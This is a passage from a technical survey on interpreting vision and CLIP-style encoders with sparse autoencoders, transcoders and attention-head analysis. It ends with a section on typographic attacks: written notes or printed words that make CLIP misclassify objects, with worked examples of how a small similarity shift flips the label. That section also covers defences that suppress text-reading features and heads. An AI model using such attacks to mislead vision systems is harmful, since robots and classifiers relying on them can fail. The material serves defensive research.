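The patch tokens of a single image also form a smooth, low-dimensional shape. Colouring each patch by its three main directions of variation gives a map that changes gradually and follows the outlines of objects. Position doesn't explain this smoothness. A linear classifier can recover a patch's exact position through layer 8, but by the last layers the positional information has shrunk to a two-dimensional plane, and the maps stay smooth after that plane is removed. The smoothness led Fel and colleagues to suspect that tokens move between a limited number of reference points, though it doesn't rule out a sparse sum, whose strengths can also change gradually from patch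 to patch.

### Tokens as mixtures of landmarks

Their alternative is the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It replaces directions with landmark points that come in groups, such as animals, colours and textures. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its landmarks, and the token is the sum of these averages:

x = Σ over active groups g of Σ over j of z(g, j) a(g, j)

with every z(g, j) ≥ 0 and Σ over j of z(g, j) = 1 in each group

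Here a(g, j) is a landmark and z(g, j) is its weight. Such a weighted average is a convex mixture, and the set of all sums that take one point from each of several sets is their Minkowski sum. The weights in a group always total 100%, so raising the "rabbit" weight lowers the weight of some other animal, whereas in the linear picture the "rabbit" strength can grow without limit.

A two-dimensional example has an animal group with landmarks rabbit (4, 1), cat (1, 1) and fox (1, 4), and a lighting group with dark (−1, 0) and bright (1, 0). A token that is half rabbit and half cat, in light halfway between dark and bright, is

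0.5 × (4, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 1)

To steer it from cat towards rabbit, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction (1, 0). Adding 1.5 gives (4, 1), which represents a complete rabbit in medium light. Adding more can't make it more of a rabbit. Up to (5, 1), the extra movement looks the same as brighter light. Beyond (5, 1), no mixture of the landmarks produces the vector. For example, adding 6 gives (8.5, 1), which would require 250% rabbit and −150% cat if the light were unchanged. The later layers then receive a vector that no image would have produced.

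If the hypothesis holds, steering should aim at a landmark and stop there. The hypothesis would also explain why steering a feature harder often stops helping or makes things worse. The plateau in Joseph and colleagues' steering test on CLIP fits it, but a saturated softmax would produce the same plateau.

The point (4, 1) in the example is also two-thirds rabbit and one-third cat in full brightness, so the same point can be described in more than one way. Fel and colleagues prove that even the complete set of activations at a layer generally doesn't determine the groups. An auditor would need more information, such as attention weights and activations from earlier layers.

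### How strong is the case for landmarks?

The theoretical argument starts from attention. A head returns a weighted average of vectors, using positive weights that sum to 1, so its output is a convex mixture. An attention block adds the outputs of its heads, which gives a Minkowski sum. This is correct for a single block, but the hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same across images. The landmarks in the proof are the vectors that the head averages, which change from image to image. The proof also doesn't cover what the MLP blocks add to a token.

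Fel and colleagues offer three observations in support, and each has other possible explanations:

- Straight lines between two tokens soon leave the region where real tokens lie, while paths that hop between neighbouring tokens stay close to it. Yet a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits only if different tokens use different groups, or if real tokens fill the region unevenly. Any curved surface would give the same result.

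- Ten landmarks per image reconstruct its tokens with less error than the SAE does. But the method chooses those ten separately for every image, whereas the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images. The comparison mainly confirms that the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions.

- After sorting, landmarks that occur together form blocks, as groups would. Sorting by cluster tends to bring out blocks in many kinds of data.

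They call the evidence preliminary, and the conference version presents the proposal as a working hypothesis. There seem to be few direct replies so far. Some later work still uses sparse dictionaries but claims less for them. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) treats SAE features as candidates that may be useful inside the network without matching any human concept. The working hypothesis gives auditors a good reason to limit the strength of steering, but it is too uncertain to justify giving up on dictionaries, especially as they can recover many known concepts.

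### A rediscovery test on DINOv3

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how many known concepts an SAE's dictionary recovers without those concepts being specified in advance. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3's patch tokens for ImageNet-1K. For each class labelled in ADE20K's image regions, they looked for the single feature whose activation best predicted whether a patch belonged to that class. They selected the SAE using training images and evaluated it on separate images.

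The baselines were k-means, which assigns each patch to one of 16,384 clusters; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions of variation; and semi-NMF, an older method that combines directions using only positive strengths. Average precision (AP) is 1 when a feature ranks every patch of a class above all other patches.

| Method | Active features per patch | Mean AP | Correct among top 16 patches | Classes with AP of at least 0.3 |
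|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.03 | 80% | 3% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.09 | 61% | 8% |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.09 | 70% | 8% |
| L1 SAE | 379 | 0.22 | 75% | 26% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 64 | 0.39 | 79% | 58% |

The SAEs clearly recovered more classes. Part of their lead over PCA may come from having many more features to choose from, but k-means had just as many clusters and did worst on AP. K-means still had the purest top patches, which shows that a cluster can be right on its top 16 patches and miss nearly all the others in the class. The best cluster for "person" fired on roads. None of the three baselines was an SAE with random directions, so the test doesn't show how much of the result depends on what the SAE learned.

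An AP of 0.3 is also a low bar for a safety check, and 42% of classes had no feature that reached it. When Beattie and colleagues repeated the test on fish, training on 56,300 images and scoring ten body parts, the rarer parts, which covered fewer patches, were harder to recover. A dictionary for a robot may therefore have a good "floor" feature and a poor one for a hand reaching round a door.

The same method recovered far less from Perception Encoder, a caption-trained model from Meta. Only 9% of classes passed, although the SAE reconstructed Perception Encoder's activations more accurately than DINOv3's. Beattie and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training produces representations that are easier to decompose, but this conclusion is tentative because they compared only one encoder of each type. Perception Encoder's developers also report that its best embeddings are not at its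 output, so the result could depend heavily on the choice of layer.

For questions without labelled regions, Beattie and colleagues rank features by how well they separate two groups of images:

selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the probability that a random image from one group activates the feature more than a random image from the other. In a test on three pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other, the top feature for each pair matched a trait that biologists already use to tell the two apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing. One of the top images had the wrong species label.

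An auditor could compare scenes where a robot stopped with scenes where it didn't, and look for the features that differ most between the two groups. The auditor would then test those features by editing images, since the groups may also differ in something irrelevant, such as the time of day.

### Features shared across encoders

A separate dictionary for every encoder makes it hard to tell whether a finding about DINOv2 applies to SigLIP. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train one dictionary for several encoders. They used the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each encoder m has its own matrices for reading and writing, but all three share one list of 6,144 features:

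h = TopK(E(m)(x(m) − b(m)))

x̂(n) = D(n) h, for every encoder n

Each training step picks one encoder at random, turns its activations into feature strengths, and uses these to reconstruct the activations of all three encoders for the same images. A feature lowers the loss most if it describes something all three represent. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in each encoder. Because features can fire equally often on different patches, Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often each feature fired in all three encoders on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Across the 1,000 most important, these shared firings averaged 27% of DINOv2's firings, 34% of SigLIP's and 33% of the supervised model's.

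They conclude that the most important features are also the most widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among features that fire together often. Some of that correlation is built into the measures, because a feature that fires more often has a higher average strength, which their measure of importance uses, and also gives all three encoders more chances to fire together.

Only 23% to 38% of the shared features had a close match (a cosine above 0.5) in an SAE trained on one encoder alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But Fel and colleagues found that ordinary TopK dictionaries differ between random seeds, so a fair comparison would need a baseline: the overlap between two single-encoder SAEs trained with different seeds.

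A few features fired only for DINOv2. They responded to lines converging on a vanishing point, surfaces that slope uphill, the top faces of boxes, or scenes viewed at an angle. This agrees with the projective cues found in the DINOv2 dictionary, although the two studies share some authors. It doesn't prove that SigLIP lacks such information, because the shared dictionary may have been too small to include SigLIP's version of it. A project page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, gives another reason for care when comparing models. After correcting for effects of model size, the researchers no longer found that larger models were more alike in their overall geometry, though the models still placed the same examples close together.

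A shared dictionary could help an auditor name some of DINOv2's features. If a feature fires on the same patches in SigLIP, the auditor can use SigLIP's text encoder to suggest a name for those image regions, then test the name on DINOv2 with edited images. This can't work for features that fire only in DINOv2, such as the perspective features. The auditor has to identify those through depth probes and changes to the scene, and they may be some of the most important features to understand for a robot that has to judge distance.

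## Finding concepts shared by images and text

An auditor can identify DINOv2's perspective features only from pictures. A CLIP-style encoder comes with a text encoder, so an auditor can type "wheelchair" and look up the matching feature. This works only if "wheelchair" is a cross-modal concept, one that the model represents in a linked way for both modalities (kinds of input, here images and text).

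To test this, the auditor needs pictures of wheelchairs, captions that mention them, and near misses of both kinds, such as pictures of office chairs and captions about hospital beds. The same feature, or a pair of linked features, should fire for the wheelchair pictures and captions and stay off for the near misses. Removing that feature or pair from both embeddings should then lower the similarity between wheelchair pictures and their captions more than it lowers the similarity between other pictures and their captions. Without this last step, the auditor knows that two signals occur together but not that CLIP uses them to match pictures with text.

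### Neurons for people and ideas

In 2005, neuroscientists reported human neurons that each responded to one person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of the written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found similar neurons in CLIP. They mainly studied a version whose image encoder is a ResNet, not a vision transformer. One neuron in its last convolutional layer responded to Spider-Man in costume or in comic-book drawings, to spiders and to images of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

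In a sample of 50 neurons, 76% were interpretable, 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the rest could not yet be explained. The labels fit best when a neuron activated strongly. Among about 650 hand-labelled images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees, more than 90% of those above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also fired for close associates such as Mike Pence.

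"Text" in this study means writing inside a picture, which the image encoder reads. The neurons therefore show that CLIP's image encoder links pictures to written names, which also makes typographic attacks possible. They don't show how the image encoder relates to the text encoder. Studying single neurons also misses some concepts. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated shape.

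### Describing attention heads in words

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked for such directions in the outputs of attention heads. After the final projection, what each head adds to the image embedding lies in the space that images and texts share, so text can describe it. Their algorithm, TextSpan, works on one head at a time:

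1. Run many images through CLIP and record what the head contributes to each embedding.
2. Encode a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT, and keep the part of each text vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
3. Take the inner product of every description with every output, and pick the description whose values vary most across the images.
4. Remove that direction from the outputs and from the other descriptions, then repeat.

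In a large CLIP model, one attention head's top descriptions included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads specialised in colours, numbers of objects or places. Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced the output of each of the 64 heads in the last four layers with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and the output of every other component with its average. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%.

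That result shows that 60 directions per head are nearly enough for classification, but it doesn't show that the labels are right. Better evidence for the labels is that the descriptions beat random directions at every number of directions tested, and that the image regions contributing most to the triangle direction contained triangles.

The method covers only a head's direct contribution. Some heads had no clear role, perhaps because the pool lacked the right description or because several heads share one role. The algorithm picks descriptions by how much they vary across the chosen images, so it may miss that a head responds to a rare hazard if none of those images show the hazard.

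Gandelsman and colleagues named the heads' roles by hand. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automated this for six CLIP models by labelling five heads manually and having ChatGPT label the others from those examples.

### Writing an image as a list of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, use words themselves as the dictionary, so there is nothing to train and nothing to label. They took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions, after removing near duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a column of a matrix C. For an image embedding z, SpLiCE finds word weights w that minimise

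‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ w(j), with every w(j) ≥ 0

This is the SAE's trade-off between error and sparsity, but with the dictionary fixed in advance. A typical image gets 5 to 20 words.

When image embeddings were rebuilt from 20 to 35 words each, zero-shot accuracy on a set of scenes was 66%, compared with 67% for the full embeddings. On a set of everyday objects, it was 83%, compared with 92%. Yet the rebuilt embeddings were often no closer in direction to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to "non-semantic" information in CLIP, such as lighting or camera angle. An auditor shouldn't treat the missing information as harmless, because a robot's controller could depend on such properties.

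The method also assumes that CLIP combines concepts by adding them. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures on one canvas and approximating the canvas's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, as the assumption predicts, but the cosine similarity between the sum and the real embedding was only about 0.76, so addition is a fair first approximation but not an exact description.

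### The modality gap

SpLiCE must also correct for the modality gap, the separation between images and texts in CLIP's shared space, before it can compare images with words. On COCO, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between two images or two captions, but near zero between an image and a caption. CLIP's loss allows this gap because it only requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong ones.

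SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding. The average image embedding decomposes into words like "flickr" and "posed", so subtracting it seems to remove little more than the fact that the input is a picture. All three of the paper's quality measures got worse without the subtraction.

Subtracting averages shifts every image embedding by the same amount, so it can't align individual concepts that point in different directions in the two modalities. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found such differences. They trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings and, for each of 65 COCO object categories, picked the feature in each SAE that best identified the category. The average cosine between the two features' directions was 0.49. Training the SAEs separately doesn't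 explain the difference on its own, because features from two separately trained image SAEs were closer together than image and text features were.

If two vectors have a cosine of 0.49, a single direction halfway between them leaves about a quarter of each one's squared length unexplained. An SAE with spare capacity can therefore reduce its error by learning "dog in pictures" and "dog in captions" as two features. Lee and colleagues prove this for very sparse data and a dictionary at least twice as large as the number of concepts.

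### Features that fire for one modality only

This kind of split is common. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an Apple model that learns by predicting image patches and text in sequence. For each feature they calculated

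modality score = average strength on images / (average strength on images + average strength on texts)

A score of 1 means that the feature fires only for images, 0 only for texts, and 0.5 equally for both. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. The pattern was stronger when features were weighted by how much the SAE uses them, and almost all of the total strength was in features that fired for a single modality.

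Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to classify inputs as images or text, to test whether these features encode little more than that distinction. Many directions did hardly better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so they seem to carry meaning that both modalities share.

An SAE keeps only the strongest features for each input, which can make a direction shared by images and text look specific to one modality. Suppose a direction gives captions scores from 0.1 to 0.5 and images scores from 0.1 to 0.4. If a feature needs a score above 0.4 to be kept, this one will fire only for captions, even though the ranges mostly overlap. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the SAE projection effect. It doesn't fully explain why features look specific to one modality, because many of the most heavily used features did separate images from texts almost perfectly. Before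 calling a feature image-only, an auditor should check its caption scores without the cut-off.

The dictionaries also varied between runs. Across five seeds on SigLIP 2, the average match between features was 0.16 for all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the 512 most used, which carried about 99% of the total strength. Changing the ratio of images to texts in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5 also left the most used features largely unchanged. Common features such as "red" or "two women" are therefore dependable, while a rare one such as "yaks" may not reappear in another run.

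### Linking image features to text features

If "surfboard in pictures" and "surfboard in captions" are separate features, the auditor needs a way to pair them. Papadimitriou and colleagues use a bridge score:

B(i, j) = average of h(i) h′(j) over matching pairs × cos(d(i), d(j))

Here h(i) is the strength of feature i on an image, h′(j) is the strength of feature j on its caption, and d(i) and d(j) are their directions. The first factor is large when the features activate together on matching image-caption pairs, and the second is large when their directions point the same way.

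For example, take one image feature, "surfboard", and two text features, "surfing" and "beach", with these strengths on four image-caption pairs:

| Pair | "Surfboard" (image) | "Surfing" (text) | "Beach" (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average product of "surfboard" and "surfing" is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and that of "surfboard" and "beach" is (6 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. If the cosines between the directions are 0.6 for "surfing" and 0.1 for "beach", the bridge scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so "surfing" ranks higher despite its lower average product.

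The inner product of a rebuilt image embedding and a rebuilt caption embedding is the sum of h(i) h′(j) d(i)·d(j) over all pairs of features. If the directions have length 1, the bridge scores add up to the average similarity between matching images and captions, and each score is one feature pair's contribution. This connects the scores to the similarity CLIP computes when it compares an image with a caption.

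A large share of a score can still come from features just being common. Shuffling the captions in the example would give an expected average product of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for "beach" and 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 for "surfing". Three quarters of the "beach" value would remain without any real match. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the scores computed on shuffled captions.

The links Papadimitriou and colleagues found were often many-to-many. A visual "surfboards" feature connected to a cluster of related caption features, and a "banana" text feature connected to pictures of bananas on tables, in people's hands and cut up. Other links covered materials ("wooden"), styles ("black and white") and actions ("holding umbrella"). These examples are convincing, but they come from an interactive viewer and don't measure how often a high score is wrong. The bridge score is also a correlation on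 COCO, so researchers should follow it with the removal test.

Training can also discourage the split from the start. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, add a penalty for each image-caption pair:

Σ √(h(j)² + h′(j)²)

The penalty is √2, or about 1.41, if an image and its caption both use the same feature at strength 1, and 2 if they use two different features. Training also hides the same random features from both, so they have to use features from the same remaining set. To test how much of the match between images and text the features preserved, Kaushik and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by comparing only the feature strengths of images and class names. Accuracy rose from 30.3% with an ordinary TopK SAE to 37.3%, but CLIP's own embeddings reach 68.6%. Lee and colleagues argue that forcing images and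 text to share features makes reconstruction worse, and prefer to train separate SAEs and match their features afterwards.

### Building sparsity into CLIP itself

Sparse CLIP, from Qin and colleagues, avoids a separate dictionary by making CLIP's own embedding sparse. It keeps CLIP's training loss but widens the final projection and applies a ReLU so that no value in the embedding is negative. The main experiment widens the projection by a factor of 72, to 55,296 values.

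This is enough to produce shared features because the vectors are non-negative, so no term in the numerator of the cosine similarity, Σ h(j) h′(j), can cancel another. An image and a caption have zero similarity only if they share no active feature, so pushing mismatched pairs apart reduces their overlap. A matching pair can score well only through features that fire for both, since a feature that fires only for images adds nothing to the numerator.

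Qin and colleagues trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, capping CLIP's similarity scale at 50 for one model and 40 for another. They found that lowering the cap makes the embedding sparser, though they couldn't fully explain why.

| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of numbers active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Average of six classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
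| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Right image ranked first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption ranked first for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Classification hardly gets worse, but retrieval does. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject, while COCO captions often mention several subjects. That focus would be a serious drawback for a robot that has to notice a person at the edge of the picture.

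Most features fired for both images and text, the reverse of what Papadimitriou and colleagues found in SAEs. This was already true after 1% of training, though individual features could still change completely. One feature changed from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" and finally to "David Beckham".

The sparser model scored 0.559 on ImageNet for Clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. A Prisma SAE scored 0.519, and the dataset baseline was 0.485. This is weak evidence that the sparser model's features are easier to interpret, because Clarity resembles the monosemanticity score that barely distinguished trained SAEs from random ones, and the Prisma SAE used a smaller CLIP model. The modality result is stronger because it follows from the training method.

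Sparse CLIP is a serious option for a developer about to train a new encoder. It adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, and Qin and colleagues can't yet say how much of its performance comes from those extra parameters. It can't replace an SAE for an auditor inspecting an encoder already in a product, because its features describe a different network from the one being inspected.

### Searching for a feature by name

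In practice, shared concepts are mainly useful for search. To find Sparse CLIP's "wheelchair" feature, an auditor encodes the word and checks which features activate. With an SAE trained on both modalities, the auditor first finds the text features, then follows their strongest bridge scores to image features. Search can also go from features to words. Qin and colleagues named features by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and listing the ones that activated each feature most.

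These names apply to features of whole-image embeddings. If a robot uses patch tokens, the auditor also needs to take the images that activate the named feature and look for patch features that fire on the wheelchair in them.

When a dictionary has separate features for images and text, naming the features by their nearest words can give absurd results. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier for blond hair on CLIP embeddings and named the features it relied on this way. The names included "cactus" and "polar bear" with an ordinary SAE, but were mostly phrases like "blonde woman" with their own SAE.

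Even with a good dictionary, a search for "crane" may return features for either the bird or the machine, because the text encoder gives the word one vector. Searching for a phrase such as "a construction crane" helps, as does testing the feature on pictures of both senses. Results can be ambiguous too. SpLiCE listed "benefit" among the top words for ImageNet's face-powder class, which makes sense only if one knows that Benefit is a cosmetics brand visible in the photographs.

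Compound nouns are difficult because their words often mean something different together than they do separately. A dog rose is a plant, and Sparse CLIP has a feature for it that also fires for rose hips, but a list of single words could only describe it as "dog" and "rose". SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together describe one animal well, but someone who saw only the list might think it referred to three. Negation is worse because CLIP gives a word and the same word with "not" in front similar embeddings, with an average cosine of 0.87, so a search for "not a person" will mostly find features for people.

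If a concept is missing from the word list, SpLiCE uses the nearest words available. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that can't be named in one or two common words, and adding the class names to the list raised accuracy considerably. Auditors should add the terms that matter for their own product, such as "infusion pump" for a hospital robot. They should also search with photographs of the object, since the image encoder may represent an object well even if the text encoder doesn't represent its name well.

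## Locating and suppressing the heads that read text in images

Searching a CLIP dictionary for "wheelchair" may return a feature that fires on both wheelchairs and signs with that word. Typographic attacks, such as writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else, exploit this overlap. OpenAI described these attacks in 2021 alongside its work on multimodal neurons. Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog led CLIP to classify it as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten notes often worked too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows a well-known case in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a note with the word "iPod" on it.

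To repair the encoder, an auditor has to find the parts that pass information about written words in the image to the output, and switch them off without damaging the rest. Researchers have tried this with SAE features and, more successfully, with attention heads.

### Why the training invites the attack

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that CLIP confuses words with objects because its training photographs often show words on products, signs and labels next to the things they name. To test for this overlap using only the image encoder, they made a picture of each ImageNet class name as written text and found which picture the encoder placed closest to each photograph. The closest picture showed the right class name for 10.6% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

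CLIP can also read meaningless strings. Shown a picture of random letters, it picked the matching string out of 20,000 candidates 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real English words. Recognising letters therefore seems partly separate from knowing what a word means, so it may be possible to remove one without the other. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a linear projection of the embedding to discard spelling. The projection raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added strings from 33.0% to 40.6%, but lowered it on the unaltered photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%.

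A small change in similarity is enough for an attack to succeed. With two candidate labels and a similarity scale of 100, the softmax gives

p(dog) = e^(100 × cos(dog)) / (e^(100 × cos(dog)) + e^(100 × cos(iPod)))

Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 with "a photo of an iPod". The probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If someone sticks a note with the word "iPod" on the dog's collar and this raises the second similarity to 0.30, the probability of "dog" drops to 1/(1 + e²), or 12%.

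In this example, the similarity to "dog" hasn't changed. The embedding still contains the dog, but none of the candidate labels describes a dog wearing a note. A defence can therefore work by weakening the word's contribution, without restoring any information about the object.

### Test sets and a first baseline

The standard tests are three sets of real photographs, most of which show an everyday object with a sticky note bearing the wrong word. RTA-100 has 1,000 images in 100 categories. The set from Materzyńska and colleagues, usually called Disentangling, has 180 images of 20 objects. PAINT has 110 images and is named after a defence that fine-tunes CLIP and then blends the new weights with the old. Researchers also print wrong class names on ImageNet photographs to make larger, artificial test sets. Results on the small sets warrant caution because a single photograph in PAINT changes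 the accuracy by 0.9 points.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, built RTA-100 and proposed the defence that later work most often compares against. They train only the vector for one invented word, [DP], and leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged. The word goes before every class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Each training pair consists of an image and a copy with a wrong word printed on it. One loss pushes CLIP towards the correct class on the altered copy. A second, weighted three times as heavily, keeps CLIP's predictions on the original close to those it makes without the prefix.

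On the smallest CLIP vision transformer, Defense-Prefix raised average accuracy on the three real test sets from 46.8% to 64.5%, while average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. It doesn't change the image embeddings, so a company that has already stored millions of them can keep using them. But it can't protect a vision-language model or a robot that takes only CLIP's image vectors, because those vectors still contain the written word and the system never uses the text prompt that contains the prefix.

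### Switching off text features

Joseph and colleagues changed the image side, using an SAE on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. They compared each feature's average strength on ImageNet-100 photographs with its strength on the same photographs with a wrong word added, and listed every feature that rose by more than 1. To catch text features the first test missed, they added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already listed. They then set all 495 listed features to zero, about 1% of the SAE's 49,152.

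| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SAE suppression | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Suppression lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Its lead of 0.01 on PAINT's 110 photographs amounts to about one photograph, although Joseph and colleagues describe the result as better than the previous state of the art. It is fairer to call suppression and Defense-Prefix equal on RTA-100 and PAINT, with Defense-Prefix ahead on Disentangling. The two are easy to combine because Defense-Prefix changes the text input and suppression changes the image encoder. The gain on Disentangling from combining them suggests that they correct partly different mistakes.

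The SAE in this experiment is at the end of the encoder, where information about the written text has already mixed with other information about the image. It can identify features associated with text, but it can't show how the text information got there.

### Tracing the word to attention heads

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where information about a printed word enters the CLS token, which summarizes the image. They trained two linear probes on this token at every layer of five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, one to predict the object and the other to predict the word printed on the image. Accuracy for the object rose gradually with depth, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then climbed steeply and passed 99% at the last layer.

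Attention blocks tended to raise both accuracies and MLP blocks to lower them. This fits the architecture, because only attention can bring information from the patches to the CLS token. The team therefore limited its search to attention heads and gave each one a typographic attention score:

T = Σ over images of (CLS attention on text patches / CLS attention on all patches)

Dividing T by the number of images gives the average share of a head's patch attention that falls on text. To measure it, Hufe and colleagues printed words across the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. On a 14 × 14 grid, a head that spreads its attention evenly would put 14% of it on the text. In the smallest model, most heads did not attend especially to the text, but a few had shares more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the network.

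A high score only makes a head a candidate. The search that follows decides which heads to switch off:

1. Rank all heads by T and start with the highest.
2. Switch off the next head together with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on ImageNet-100 with and without printed words.
3. Skip the head if accuracy on the images with printed words doesn't improve.
4. Otherwise keep it switched off, provided that accuracy on ordinary images stays within one point of the original model's.
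5. Stop at the first head that breaks this limit, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

Switching a head off here means setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero while leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. The search selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next size up, the largest share (10.1%) in any of the five models.

On ImageNet-100 with printed words, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points. On the three sets of real photographs, it rose by 9 to 31 points, although the search had used only printed text. Ordinary accuracy stayed within a point of the original except in the second-smallest model, which lost 1.7 points on aircraft types and 1.2 on food.

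A separate experiment tested whether the chosen heads really cause the error. A head's attention from the CLS token always adds up to 1, and part of it can go back to the CLS token itself. Hufe and colleagues set that part to a value α and scaled the attention on the patches to fill the remainder:

new attention on patch t = (1 − α) × old attention on patch t / total old attention on patches

If a head puts 0.2 of its attention on the CLS token, 0.6 on a written label and 0.2 on the rest of the picture, setting α to 0.6 lowers the label's share to 0.3 and the rest of the picture's to 0.1. With α = 1, the head puts no attention on the patches. Raising α in the chosen heads made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This graded response in both directions is better evidence that the heads play a causal role than a single comparison between on and off.

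The highest-scoring head in the smallest model appears to make a similar adjustment without intervention. It puts more of its attention on patches when an image contains text. It also put a lot of attention on patches in some ordinary ImageNet photographs, where the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags.

The same procedure worked on a medical version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma test set, adding misleading words to the images cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the chosen heads off, accuracy on those images was 81.4%, and on the unaltered images it was 84.4%.

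### A dictionary for each head

Attention on a patch shows where a head gets its information, but not what the information is. A head that attends to a label's patches may be using their colour or sharp edges rather than the text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving every head its own dictionary.

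Their tool is a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the result of a computation instead of reconstructing its input. Let x(1), …, x(H) be the outputs of the H heads in one attention block, and let o be what the block adds to the residual stream after mixing them. Each head has its own encoder matrix E(i), and all heads share one decoder D:

z = TopK([E(1)x(1), …, E(H)x(H)] + b)

ô = Dz + c

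Training minimises ‖o − ô‖². Every feature in z depends on a single head, so anything learned about the feature applies to that head. The team trained these transcoders on the last fifth of the layers in five OpenCLIP models, with 128 active features and 16 times as many features as dimensions.

Two scores then identify the heads that handle text. The first is Clarity, the image-similarity score that Qin and colleagues used for Sparse CLIP. A "mallard" feature scores high because it fires on photographs that look alike, while a text feature scores low because it fires on product labels, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common except the writing. Liu and colleagues flag a head if the average Clarity of its features is more than one standard deviation below the mean for its layer. Low Clarity could also mean that a feature is incoherent, so the score needs to be checked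 against the effect of switching each head off. On ViT-B/16, the smallest of the five models, the ranking by Clarity correlated at 0.71 with the ranking by the measured benefit of switching heads off. On the larger ViT-H/14, the correlation was only 0.40.

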